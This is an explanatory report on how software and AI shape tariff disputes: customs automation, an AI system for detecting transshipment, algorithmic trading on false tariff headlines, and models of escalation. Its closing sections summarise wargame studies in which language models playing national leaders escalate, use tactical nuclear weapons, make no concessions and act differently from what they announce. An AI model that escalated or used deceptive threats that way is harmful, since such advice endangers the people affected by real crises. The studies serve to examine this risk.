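The European Union needs its member states' agreement before it can retaliate. When the United States imposed 25% tariffs on steel and aluminium on 12 March 2025, the European Commission, the EU's executive, began preparing tariffs on American goods worth about €21 billion. It consulted businesses on which products to include and submitted the resulting list to a committee of the 27 member states, which approved it on 9 April. Trump paused many of his tariffs the same day, and the Commission suspended its own before collecting any.

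The vote requires a qualified majority, which is at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The Commission can go ahead if a qualified majority votes in favour, and is blocked if a qualified majority votes against. If there is no qualified majority either way, the Commission can usually proceed.

Software could have drafted a list of American goods to tariff in an afternoon by searching for products that Europeans can easily buy elsewhere. Bourbon would have been a natural candidate. But wine-producing countries objected because Trump had threatened a 200% tariff on European wine and spirits, and the Commission dropped bourbon from its April list. Trade data can show how much wine France sells to America, but French ministers had to decide whether to risk those sales.

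The Anti-Coercion Instrument, a 2023 regulation against countries that use trade to force a change of policy, is a stronger measure and takes much longer. The Commission has about four months to examine the case, and member states then have eight to ten weeks to vote on whether the pressure counts as coercion. If talks fail, the Commission has about six months to set out a response, which could include limits on services or public contracts. The whole procedure could last a year, most of it for consultation, negotiation and voting. Faster analysis would mainly help in the first four months.

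### From the announcement to the customs computer

Once someone has signed a tariff, customs software needs a rule for every product it covers. The US tariff schedule has more than 17,000 product codes, and the rules for one tariff can differ by country. National Law Review's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Imports* (2026) explains the rules for the forced-labour tariffs. Suppose the ordinary duty on a product is 4%. If the product comes from Britain, the new 10% duty is added, for a total of 14%. If it comes from Germany, the importer pays the higher of the ordinary duty and 10%, so the total is 10%. Japan's total is calculated the same way as Germany's, but with a new rate of 12.5%, so the importer pays 12.5%. For Vietnam, a new 12.5% duty is added to the ordinary 4%, for a total of 16.5%.

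The tariff exempts steel, cars, some farm goods and many other products. Goods already at sea when it began were also exempt if they cleared customs within four days. A tired customs officer could easily confuse these rules, but software applies them the same way every time. This step suits software because officials have already made the choices and written them down.

Software works less well when a tariff rule depends on information that importers lack. Some of the 2025 metals tariffs applied only to the value of the steel, aluminium or copper inside a product. An importer of washing machines, for example, would have had to document what the metal in them was worth. Faster computers would not have helped, because that information was in suppliers' accounts. Brookings reports that the rule proved hard to administer, and that the government later dropped most of these calculations and taxed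 the full value of a shorter list of products. That made the tariffs simpler to collect but raised the average rate.

At this stage, importers use their own software to suggest a product code from a description, add up the duties and alert them when a rate changes. Choosing the code is usually the hardest part, since a "plastic box with electronic lock" could plausibly belong under plastics or locks. A company can check the suggested code or ask customs for a ruling, but it remains legally responsible for the declaration whichever program it used.

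US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) collects an estimated duty when the goods arrive. It fixes the final amount in a step called liquidation, often many months later. Until then, an officer can question the product code, the value or the country of origin.

### The "detective border"

When tariffs differ between countries, importers have an incentive to lie about where goods come from. If the tariff is 50% on a pump from China and 20% on the same pump from Vietnam, an importer saves $300 by falsely labeling a $1,000 Chinese pump as Vietnamese. Sending goods through a third country to disguise their origin is called illegal transshipment.

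In August 2026, the Trump administration announced an AI system to catch tariff evasion through transshipment. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026), a report from the office of trade adviser Peter Navarro, calls the system a "Detective Border". The software would compare a shipment's declared origin with its route, its product code, the owners of the companies involved and what the factory can make. For example, if a Vietnamese factory with room for 10,000 pumps a month ships 40,000 to America, the software could flag the extra 30,000. Other programs would look for mismatches between the paperwork and X-ray images or markings on the container.

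The White House reports that CBP already uses AI for parts of this system: picking out risky shipments, inspecting containers without opening them and detecting unusual patterns. It is less clear how far along the combined system is. In June, Navarro (2026) wrote in *Trump's New Order Secures America's Customs Border* that CBP was rapidly deploying it, but in September, Cooley's *White House Steps Up Trade Fraud Enforcement With AI* (2026) still described it as under development. Navarro also wrote that a customs order signed in June would give the system better data on importers and their owners, but the White House admits that CBP has not fully carried out that order.

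The announcement concerns only enforcement. As Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) points out, the White House report imposes no new tariff and does not change the rules of origin. People still set the rates, and the software is used to identify importers who avoid paying them.

Navarro writes in *A Warning to the World* that as soon as a flagged shipment reaches port, CBP sends the importer a Form 28, a formal request for information. The importer then "will likely" receive a Form 29, which announces enforcement. In principle, the company can clear itself by answering the Form 28 with factory records and invoices. But if most companies receive a Form 29 whatever they send, the request is only a formality, much like the approval of a strike by a reviewer who has no time to examine it.

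### How much cheating is there?

The White House cites five estimates of how much trade to look for, ranging from $40 billion to $303 billion a year. It acknowledges that the estimates use different methods and definitions and should not be added together or compared directly.

One method, used by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, is to look for products where China's share of American imports has fallen while a third country has bought more from China and gained a larger share of the American market. Transshipment can produce this pattern, but so can lawful trade. For example, Vietnamese farmers may be buying more Chinese pumps while a new Vietnamese factory sells its own pumps to America. The council's estimate ranges from about $34 billion to $90 billion, and the higher figure can include trade that existed before the tariffs.

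The Commerce Department found that imports of 459 product groups from China fell by $109 billion in 2025 while imports of the same products from elsewhere rose. Some of that shift is companies buying from other countries, as the tariffs encouraged them to do. A stricter Commerce test counts goods only if the same product entered a region from China and left it for America within the same quarter. By that test, $67 billion in goods passed through Mexico, India and Vietnam. This is better evidence of rerouting, though a region that both makes and imports a product, such as pumps, could still produce a false match.

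Altana, a supply-chain software company, supplied the $303 billion figure, which is based on tracking goods from one facility to another. The White House concedes the figure may include real manufacturing and ordinary shipping. Exiger, another supply-chain software company, put the total at about $75 billion. Navarro says the government is working with Exiger on the detective border, so the firm has a commercial interest in the problem being large. Exiger's estimate is near the middle of the range, but outsiders can't check the private data behind it.

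In the Bloomberg report *Trump admin deploys AI to crack down on China-linked tariff dodging*, Curtis concludes that it is unclear how much of the shift in trade is illicit. This makes the accuracy of a flag uncertain too, because it depends on how common cheating is, just as the accuracy of a drone's tank detections depends on how common tanks are.

Suppose the software flags 90% of illegal shipments and 5% of lawful ones. These rates are hypothetical because Navarro claims "a very high degree of accuracy" without giving a figure, and his office's report contains no error rate. America imports roughly $3.3 trillion of goods a year. If illegal goods make up the same share of shipments as they do of import value, the three estimates lead to very different results.

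| Estimate of illegal trade | Illegal shipments per 1,000 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (Goldman Sachs) | 12 | 18% |
| $75 billion (Exiger) | 23 | 30% |
| $303 billion (Altana) | 92 | 65% |

CBP could improve these figures by searching only the routes where cheating is most common. But it would need to know which routes those are, and the White House's list of risky places has more than 40 entries, including Canada, Japan and the whole European Union.

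### Lawful trade that looks like fraud

Many companies did move production out of China after the first tariffs in 2018. A Chinese firm that builds a pump factory in Vietnam has a Chinese owner, Chinese parts, a new address and fast-growing sales to America. A business that fraudulently relabels Chinese goods may have all of these too. Evidence of what each business can make should help distinguish them, if it is kept up to date.

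A product's origin is sometimes disputed. Its legal origin is generally the last country where it underwent "substantial transformation", meaning it became a new and different article. If workers in Vietnam fit a Chinese motor into a Vietnamese casing, lawyers can disagree about whether the workers made a pump or merely assembled one. The White House complains that the standard comes from court cases instead of a precise statute, and that officials apply it inconsistently. Software trained on those decisions would learn the same inconsistencies.

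A wrong flag is less harmful than a wrong drone strike, but it can still do a lot of damage. The importer may have to gather records from suppliers in several countries, and a small firm might pay the higher duty because that costs less than hiring a lawyer. The White House also wants penalties to include exclusion from the American market. On the day its report came out, the Justice Department named trade fraud a top enforcement priority, so an importer could face a criminal investigation.

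Smugglers will adapt as well. Exiger treats goods that stay in a third country for less than 90 days as a sign of transshipment. Now that the White House has published this threshold, smugglers can avoid it by storing goods for 91 days, if the tariff saving covers the cost of the warehouse. To detect this, CBP would need to inspect some unflagged shipments at random, because officers who open only flagged containers won't find the shipments the software misses.

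Supporters of the system can fairly say that the old methods were poor. Curtis describes complex cases that take years to build while the goods keep arriving. The White House reports that in the first 526 days of Trump's second term, CBP found problems with about 324,000 shipments it had already released, up from about 94,000 in the previous 526 days. The duties and other revenue at stake rose from $9.6 billion to $25.8 billion.

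Those figures don't show that AI caused the increase. Higher tariffs give people more reason to cheat and make each mistake more expensive, and complicated rules lead honest importers to make more mistakes. The average amount per shipment fell from about $102,000 to $80,000, even though tariffs had risen. CBP may be finding smaller frauds that it used to miss, or more minor errors.

### Paying back $166 billion

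The Court of International Trade ordered refunds after the Supreme Court's February ruling, which had not done so. CBP then had to find the unlawful duty in more than 53 million entries from over 330,000 importers. If an importer paid $250 in ordinary duty, $2,500 under an older China tariff and $1,000 under the emergency law, the software has to refund only the $1,000.

CBP opened an online refund system on 20 April, three days after a broad court order. By 26 October, it had validated about 44 million entries and nearly $138 billion in refunds, according to National Law Review's *The Government Challenges Broad IEEPA Tariff Refunds*. Validation comes before payment, so importers had not necessarily received all of that money. At five minutes an entry, clerks would have needed about 1,800 working years to do the checking that the software did.

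Law360's *Next Phase Of IEEPA Refund System 'Temporarily Delayed'* reports that CBP postponed one phase of the refund system to make sure it would not wrongly change other duties. In July, the trade court ordered refunds on older entries in some 3,700 lawsuits, and the phase that handles them opened on 6 October. A wait of less than three months seems reasonable because one faulty rule could affect thousands of companies at once.

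Legal deadlines cause the more stubborn delays. CBP's portal generally accepts entries until 80 days after liquidation, because the government argues that it can reopen them on its own only within 90 days. Importers normally have 180 days to protest. If CBP liquidated an entry on 1 March 2026, the portal closed to it on 20 May, but the importer could protest until 28 August. A company that applied in June would have been too late for the portal's automatic process but could still have filed a protest, with no guarantee of success.

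For older entries, the government insists that each importer needs its own court order, and it has appealed the broad order that covered companies that never sued. National Law Review's *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues as Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* (2026) reports that a judge allowed importers to proceed as a group on 8 October. *Despite Trump administration's efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the motion that followed in November for automatic refunds to all eligible importers. CBP's computers already hold records of what those importers paid, but the courts still have to decide whether those that never sued can get refunds.

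## How trading programs react to tariff news

Traders reprice a carmaker's shares within seconds of a tariff announcement. Many of them use programs that place orders without a person approving each one.

### From headline to order

Suppose a news agency publishes the headline "White House pauses car tariffs for 90 days". A news-reading program receives it over a data feed and looks for words that its rules cover. "Tariffs" usually counts as bad news for carmakers, but "pauses" reverses that, so the program scores the headline +0.8 on a scale from −1 to +1. Based on past headlines with similar scores, it estimates that carmakers' shares will rise by 2%. It then creates an order to buy the shares at up to 1% above the current price, checks the order against the firm's limits and sends it to the exchange.

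A simple program can do all this in less than a thousandth of a second, while a person who reads four words a second needs two seconds just to read the headline.

Trading rules based on keywords are fast but crude. A program that looks for "pauses" near "tariffs" might buy shares after the headline "Senator pauses speech on tariffs". A large language model would rarely make that mistake, but it takes much longer to answer, and by then faster programs have already moved the price.

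*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, gives the example of a currency dealer that uses language models to turn news and analysts' reports into signals of the market's mood. Other models use those signals to forecast prices, a trading algorithm decides how, where and when to trade, and automatic checks block any order that breaks the firm's limits. The language models are several steps removed from the trade because they are too slow to place it themselves.

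Neither kind of program can determine from the words alone whether a headline is true, and a firm may not need to know before it trades. Suppose buying early earns 5% if the headline is true and loses only 1% if it is false, because the program sells quickly after a denial. The firm breaks even if just one in six such headlines is true. Waiting for confirmation would avoid the small losses but miss most of the gains.

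### Which programs are trading today

Programs that learn from data already do much of the trading in shares. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) cites another study's estimate that they account for 60–70% of the volume in the United States and other large markets. The estimate doesn't separate programs that read news from those that only follow prices.

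Language models seem to have a much smaller role. FMSB understands from talking to its members that firms do not yet use generative AI, the kind that writes text, to trade directly. *Agents of change*, a speech by a deputy governor of the Bank of England (Breeden, 2026), similarly reports that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but it cites FMSB's review for this, so it is not independent evidence. FMSB's members also have an interest in persuading regulators that existing controls are good enough, and they could easily miss a small fund that lets a chatbot place its orders.

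*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a study by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, finds that fully autonomous trading by AI agents is not widespread. But it cites a 2024 survey in which 43% of investment managers already used AI to bring material such as news, social media posts and satellite images into their models. A false report can therefore influence trades even if no language model places an order.

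### Thirty-three minutes in April 2025

Share prices fell for days after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs on 2 April 2025. On Monday 7 April, the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, opened 4.7% down. An hour earlier, a Fox News host had asked Trump's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide.

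*Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause, but markets rallied* (Czopek, 2025) traces how a Trump official's answer became a false headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The table also includes market values from Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* and a description of the trading floor from Michigan Public (2025).

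| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:08–10:09 | Share prices start to climb. Trading desks begin passing the headline around, according to the owner of an X account called Hammer Capital. |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital posts the headline to its nearly 700 followers and adds "Mother of all squeezes incoming". |
| 10:12 | Traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. |
| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous X account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posts the headline. |
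| 10:14 | ForexLive, a market news site, warns that the source is unclear. At about this time, CNBC's presenters repeat the claim on air. Reuters then publishes it, citing CNBC. |
| 10:18 | The S&P 500 has gained $2.4 trillion in ten minutes. |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House press secretary has called the story "fake news". |
| 10:38 | A White House account denies the story on X. |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion since its peak. |

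The White House took more than 20 minutes to deny the false report of a tariff pause, partly because it at first seemed as confused as everyone else, according to NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*. The index ended the day down 0.2%. Two days later, Trump announced a real 90-day pause that excluded China.

News outlets report different sizes for the jump because they measure it from different starting points. Fortune (2025) reports a rise of over 7%, while The Journal, an Irish news site, reports a rise of nearly 6% from just before the headline appeared. The index moved from 4.7% down to 3.4% up, a rise of about 8.5%. If 6% of that came after the headline, the index had already recovered about 2% from its low, so the headline cannot have caused the whole swing.

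### Who was buying?

AFM largely blames trading models. It says a false post from a small X account spread online, programs read it, and their simultaneous reactions reinforced one another. This is plausible, since some programs read social media. But AFM provides no order records to support it, and prices began rising about two minutes before the earliest post that Czopek found.

The timing is consistent with both programs and people buying. A program could have bought within a second of the headline reaching the trading desks, which would explain the early start. The rise then lasted ten minutes, long enough for people to hear the news, believe it and buy. But programs may still have done most of the buying, because they often split a large order into small pieces and trade for much longer than ten minutes.

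People certainly helped the story spread. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the Wall Street Journal that they trusted the headline partly because the market was rising. The resulting post reached 850,000 followers, some of whom probably bought shares and pushed prices up further, a loop that can work without any software. CNBC's presenters repeated the claim while trying to explain the same rally.

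To measure what share of the buying came from programs, investigators would need to match each order to the account that placed it and find out whether a person or a program controlled that account.

### When the buyers withdraw

The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how automated selling can trigger more automated selling, though it was unrelated to tariffs or language models. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes before recovering. Regulators later studied the trading records in detail.

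A large investor triggered the crash when it set out to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, which summarises the regulators' findings, reports that the investor's program sold the contracts within 20 minutes. Each minute, the program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

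Suppose a program sells contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. High-frequency trading firms, which buy and sell within fractions of a second, buy those contracts and quickly trade them among themselves. If that raises the volume to 30,000, the program then sells 2,700, tripling its selling even though no new investor wants to keep the contracts.

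As prices fell, many firms that normally stand ready to buy withdrew. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, an outline of the official report, notes that so few orders remained for some securities that they traded at absurd prices. Each firm had good reason to withdraw, because a program designed for normal conditions should stop when prices no longer make sense. But because many stopped at once, sellers had almost nobody to sell to.

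The staffs of the two main US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, concluded in their official report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), that heavy trading is not a reliable sign that a market has plenty of willing buyers. A program guided only by volume can therefore sell fastest when the market is least able to absorb the sales.

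### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The failure at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, involved a single company's software. On 1 August 2012, a program that routed Knight's customers' orders to the exchanges ran discontinued code. According to the law firm WilmerHale, it sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second, to fill 212 small customer orders.

The SEC found that Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost over $460 million, roughly $10 million per minute of the malfunction. If the loss built up evenly, stopping the program after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million.

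Knight's software kept sending orders while staff looked for the fault. According to Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm's risk monitor was not linked to the software that sent orders, so trading continued after Knight reached its own financial limits. Before the market opened, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails identifying the error, but Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and nobody acted on them. The firm had people on the loop, but they could not diagnose the problem quickly enough, and there was no automatic stop that would have worked without a diagnosis.

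Firms now place independent checks between a trading program and the exchange, according to FMSB. The checks include caps on order size and on the firm's total position. They work even if nobody understands why the program generated an order, which makes them especially useful for AI models whose calculations are hard to explain.

### What a trading halt can do

An exchange can also halt all trading for a set time once prices have moved by a set amount. In the United States, if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, all share trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply at or after 3:25 p.m. Exchanges can also pause trading in a single share for five minutes if its price moves too far from its recent average.

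A trading halt gives people time to check a headline, switch off a faulty program, cancel orders or find money to buy. Even a halt too short for anyone to investigate anything can help, because new buy orders can arrive while the selling has stopped. During the 2010 crash, the futures exchange's computers automatically paused trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover.

The false headline of April 2025 did not trigger a market-wide halt. The index moved by more than 8% that morning, but only a fall of at least 7% from the previous close triggers a halt, and the index never fell that far below Friday's close. A 15-minute halt at the 10:18 peak would have ended at 10:33, just as the denial came out, while a five-minute halt would have ended before the denial.

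The prospect of a halt can also speed up selling. An investor who needs cash by evening might wait if the market is down 4%. At 6%, she may sell immediately because she fears a halt will stop her from selling later, and her sale pushes the market closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. Trading programs could strengthen it if their designers program them to sell before a halt.

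China's stock market seemed to show this effect in January 2016, when a new rule stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On both 4 and 7 January, prices fell 5%, and within minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7%. On 7 January, trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the rule after four trading days.

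Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including worries about China's currency, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the rule caused. Setting the two thresholds so close together probably made the fall worse. American share prices fell far enough to trigger the 7% halt on four days in March 2020, but never far enough to trigger the next one at 13%.

Breeden asked in her speech whether AI trading will need its own market-wide circuit breakers (trading halts) or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown.

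### Ten firms with one model

Limits inside each firm do not prevent many firms from making the same mistake at once. Suppose ten firms each have a 10% chance of buying on a false headline, and each firm's limit is $50 million. If their programs are unrelated, one firm on average will buy, and all ten will almost never buy at once. If they all depend on the same model and it gives them the same answer, usually none will buy, but one time in ten all of them will, sending $500 million in orders to the market together without any firm exceeding its limit.

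The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warned that more advanced AI trading could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike under stress, which would amplify shocks. Finextra, summarising the warning, points to firms' reliance on a small number of shared models and data sets. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, told a parliamentary committee that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that presents a risk to the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly.

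The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record experts' concern that firms can suffer similar failures even when their models differ, because they share other dependencies. A news feed is one example. If Reuters publishes a false tariff report, two very different programs can both interpret it correctly and buy.

FMSB is less worried, and argues that the independent checks at each firm limit the damage and that human traders can also act alike. Human traders certainly can, as the cheering on the exchange floor showed. The argument about checks is weaker, because in the ten-firm example they would let all $500 million through.

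Experiments with simulated investors complicate the argument about shared models. Anand and colleagues gave AI agents shares in an imaginary fund and had each decide whether to stay invested or withdraw. If too many withdraw, the fund can collapse, so each agent has to consider both the fund's financial health and what the others will do.

Some agents used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choice brings the highest reward. All of these agents withdrew, even when the fund could survive a mass withdrawal. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which one bad experience discourages a learner from trying again.

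Suppose withdrawing always pays 1, while staying pays 2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise. Staying is better because it pays 1.6 on average. But if a program values staying at 1.6 and moves its estimate halfway towards each new result, a single failure cuts the estimate to 0.8. If the program always picks the option with the higher estimate, it will then withdraw every time and never discover that its estimate for staying is too low.

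The other agents, which were language models, never withdrew from a strong fund, but when its condition was middling, some withdrew and others did not. The models were identical and had the same instructions, yet they made different predictions about what the others would do. When Anand and colleagues gave each model its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the models' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. Firms that share a language model will therefore not necessarily make the same trade, but they might do so even when their information differs.

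These results are weak evidence about how trading programs react to tariff headlines, because the agents were deciding whether to leave a fund, with no rumour to check and no pressure to trade before others. In June 2026, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched a more realistic test with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) will compare language models with rule-based programs as managers of simulated investment portfolios and look for conditions that make their decisions more alike. It is designed to study how managers allocate money over time, so it may provide little evidence about the first few seconds after a headline.

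## What happens when automated systems answer each other

Trading programs mostly react to the same headlines and prices, while two governments in a tariff dispute, or two armies facing each other, react to each other's latest actions. When each side responds with a stronger measure than the last, the conflict escalates. Software could make this worse by responding more forcefully than people would, faster, or both.

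### A simple model of escalation

Suppose each side takes the other's last measure, multiplies it by a factor k, and does that in return. The measure could be a tariff rate or a number of drones. If a dispute starts at 10 units and k is 1.2, the replies are 12, 14.4, 17.3 and so on. After n replies, the size of the measure is:

10 × kⁿ

That comes to about 62 after ten replies. With a k of 0.8, the measure falls to about 1 after ten replies. If k is exactly 1, the two sides match each other and the measure stays at 10.

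The two sides can have different factors. If one country always retaliates 50% harder (k = 1.5) and the other answers with 60% of what it received (k = 0.6), each pair of replies multiplies the size of the measure by 0.9, and the dispute slowly fades. A restrained government can therefore end an exchange with an aggressive one, though it faces larger measures than it imposes.

Misunderstandings raise k. Suppose both governments intend to answer with 90% of what they received, but each overestimates the other's last measure by 25%. The real k is 0.9 × 1.25, or about 1.13. After ten replies, a dispute that should have shrunk from 10 units to 3.5 has grown to about 32, although both governments believe they are showing restraint.

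Automation can raise or lower k. A program doesn't get angry or worry about looking weak, and its designers can program it never to respond more severely than the other side just did. But k may rise if the designers reward the program for winning, or if it replaces an adviser who would have suggested a milder response.

Automation can also shorten the time per reply. Ten replies take ten weeks if each needs a weekly meeting, but only ten minutes if a program replies once a minute without meetings. The measure reaches 62 either way, but people have far less time to step in when the replies are automated. If an official needs half an hour to find out what is happening and stop it, she can do so before the next reply in the weekly dispute, but in the automated one, thirty replies will have gone by and the measure will have passed 2,300.

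Speed does much less harm when k is below 1, because the dispute fades sooner. The worst case is a system that increases both speed and k, for example by replying too fast to correct a misunderstanding.

### Nine days in April 2025

The tariff increases between the United States and China in April 2025 followed this pattern for a while, although people made every decision. The increases began with the 34% tariff that the American trade-deficit formula produced.

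| Date | Who acted | New tariff on the other's goods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 April | United States | 34% |
| 4 April | China | 34% |
| 8 April | United States | 84% |
| 9 April | China | 84% |
| 9 April | United States | 125% |
| 11 April | China | 125% |

These rates leave out the 20% that President Trump had added to tariffs on Chinese goods earlier in the year, which brought the American total to 145%.

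China matched the American rate each time, so its k was 1. The American replies multiplied the rate by about 2.5 and then by about 1.5. k averaged about 1.3 over all five replies. Five more replies at that pace would have raised the rate to roughly 460%.

Instead, the increases stopped. On 11 April, China's finance ministry said American goods could no longer sell in China at such rates and it would ignore further US increases. Tariffs have a natural ceiling, because raising a tariff that has already stopped trade can't reduce that trade any further. At the US rate of 145%, a $100 Chinese product already cost an American importer $245.

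Pressure at home probably slowed the American side too. Share and government bond prices had fallen sharply by 9 April, when Trump paused the higher tariffs on most other countries. Two days later, his administration exempted smartphones, computers and some other electronics from the new tariffs on China. But falling markets can't be the whole explanation, since Trump raised China's rate on the same day he lowered almost everyone else's.

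The rates had risen in nine days and then stayed up for a month. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 10 and 11 May, and on 12 May they announced that each side would cut its 125% tariff to 10% for 90 days. A government can raise a tariff by itself, but neither government wanted to cut its own unless the other did the same. Software that only chose rates would therefore speed up increases more than cuts.

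If two programs had followed the same rules as the two governments, they could have gone through all six rates in a few minutes. The ceiling would have stopped them too, but only if a designer had included it. The governments would not have had the week in which markets fell and importers complained. Delay helped in Europe, where the EU's slower procedure let it suspend its retaliation before collecting any duties.

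A single number also leaves out part of the dispute. On 4 April, China restricted exports of seven rare-earth metals, some of which American manufacturers need for magnets and can't easily buy elsewhere. A government whose tariffs have reached the ceiling can turn to other measures, such as export restrictions, so a ceiling on tariffs doesn't limit the whole dispute.

### The fear of an accidental war

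The feared military equivalent is a "flash war", named after the flash crash of 2010. Suppose two rival countries, A and B, patrol a strait with armed drones and have set their weapons to respond to attacks without approval. Jamming pushes one of A's drones 300 metres off course and across the border. B's software classifies it as an attacker and shoots it down. A's software sends three drones to destroy the launcher that fired. B's software treats the three drones as a raid and fires on the airfield they came from.

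The only malfunction in this scenario is one navigation error, and every reply could follow the rules the two armies set. But military replies can escalate further than tariffs, and the two countries may be at war before an officer on either side works out what happened to the first drone.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that the speed, autonomy and possible unpredictability of military AI create new paths to escalation that traditional deterrence may be inadequate to prevent. They also describe a practical obstacle to agreed limits. During the Cold War, inspectors learned to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument can show how an opponent's software will respond to a drone that strays across the border, so each side has to guess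 the other's k in the model.

Even people who favour military use of language models accept part of this worry. Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that leaders in a crisis often need to slow things down and put themselves in the opponent's position. A system valued for its speed and lack of emotion could be bad at both.

A government might also automate its replies on purpose. Payne, a strategy researcher at King's College London, cites experiments suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible if an automated system backs it, because the leader has less power to back down. If both sides reason this way, each makes its threat more convincing but loses a chance to correct a mistake.

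Nobody has publicly confirmed a clash in which two sides' weapons responded to each other without human involvement. The most likely reason is that few opposing forces both have weapons that can do this. The longest-serving autonomous weapons are mostly defensive. When a Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile, the attacker loses a missile, but its software has little new to respond to. Automated systems have also made fatal mistakes, but the other side didn't respond automatically. In 2003, for example, an American Patriot battery shot down a British jet, but Britain was an ally and did not fire back.

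A flash war could also be hard to recognise. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones with some autonomy, but they are already at war, so an extra burst of fire between machines would not stand out. Investigators would need both sides' records to show that software had driven the exchange. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The other two are Israel and North Korea.

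The lack of a confirmed case is only slightly reassuring, because the conditions for one are so new. If the risk were 5% a year, the chance of three years without a clash would still be 86%. However, the scenario is still hypothetical, and nobody has the data to say how likely it is.

### Language models in charge of countries

Researchers have tried to fill this gap by having language models play governments in simulated crises. These experiments have little relevance to missile defences, which run on very different software, and more to systems that advise commanders or ministers on how to respond.

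*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a wargame with eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, all now several generations old. They ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios: one neutral, one that opened with an invasion and one that opened with a cyberattack.

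The researchers scored each action, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear strike. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5 changed the most. In the neutral scenario, its average score rose from about 10 to 26, roughly equivalent to a k of 1.07 per day. In some runs, the score also jumped by more than 50% in a single day, with no pattern they could predict.

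In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per run, or 0.2% of the hundreds of actions the eight countries took. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A raw version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once output "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason, used them about 20 times per run.

The scoring probably exaggerates the general trend. An act of posturing adds 4 points and a peace offer subtracts 2, so a country that does one of each still counts as escalating. The nuclear strikes are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the scoring.

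Newer models have not been obviously less aggressive. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

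Every game included nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only about 25% of the time. The models could make any of eight concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, but made none in about 650 choices. Their mildest move was to return to their starting position, which they did 45 times.

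All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because of a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's move with a more aggressive one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, so the accidents slightly escalated choices that were already extreme. Each accident was visible only to the player whose move was replaced, so it looked like a deliberate attack to the opponent. This kind of misunderstanding raises k.

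### What a deadline does

In games without a time limit, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a time limit, it used them every time and won 75% of its games. Its opponents had learned to predict restraint from it. In one 12-turn game, Claude was comfortably ahead on turn 11 and suggested that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won.

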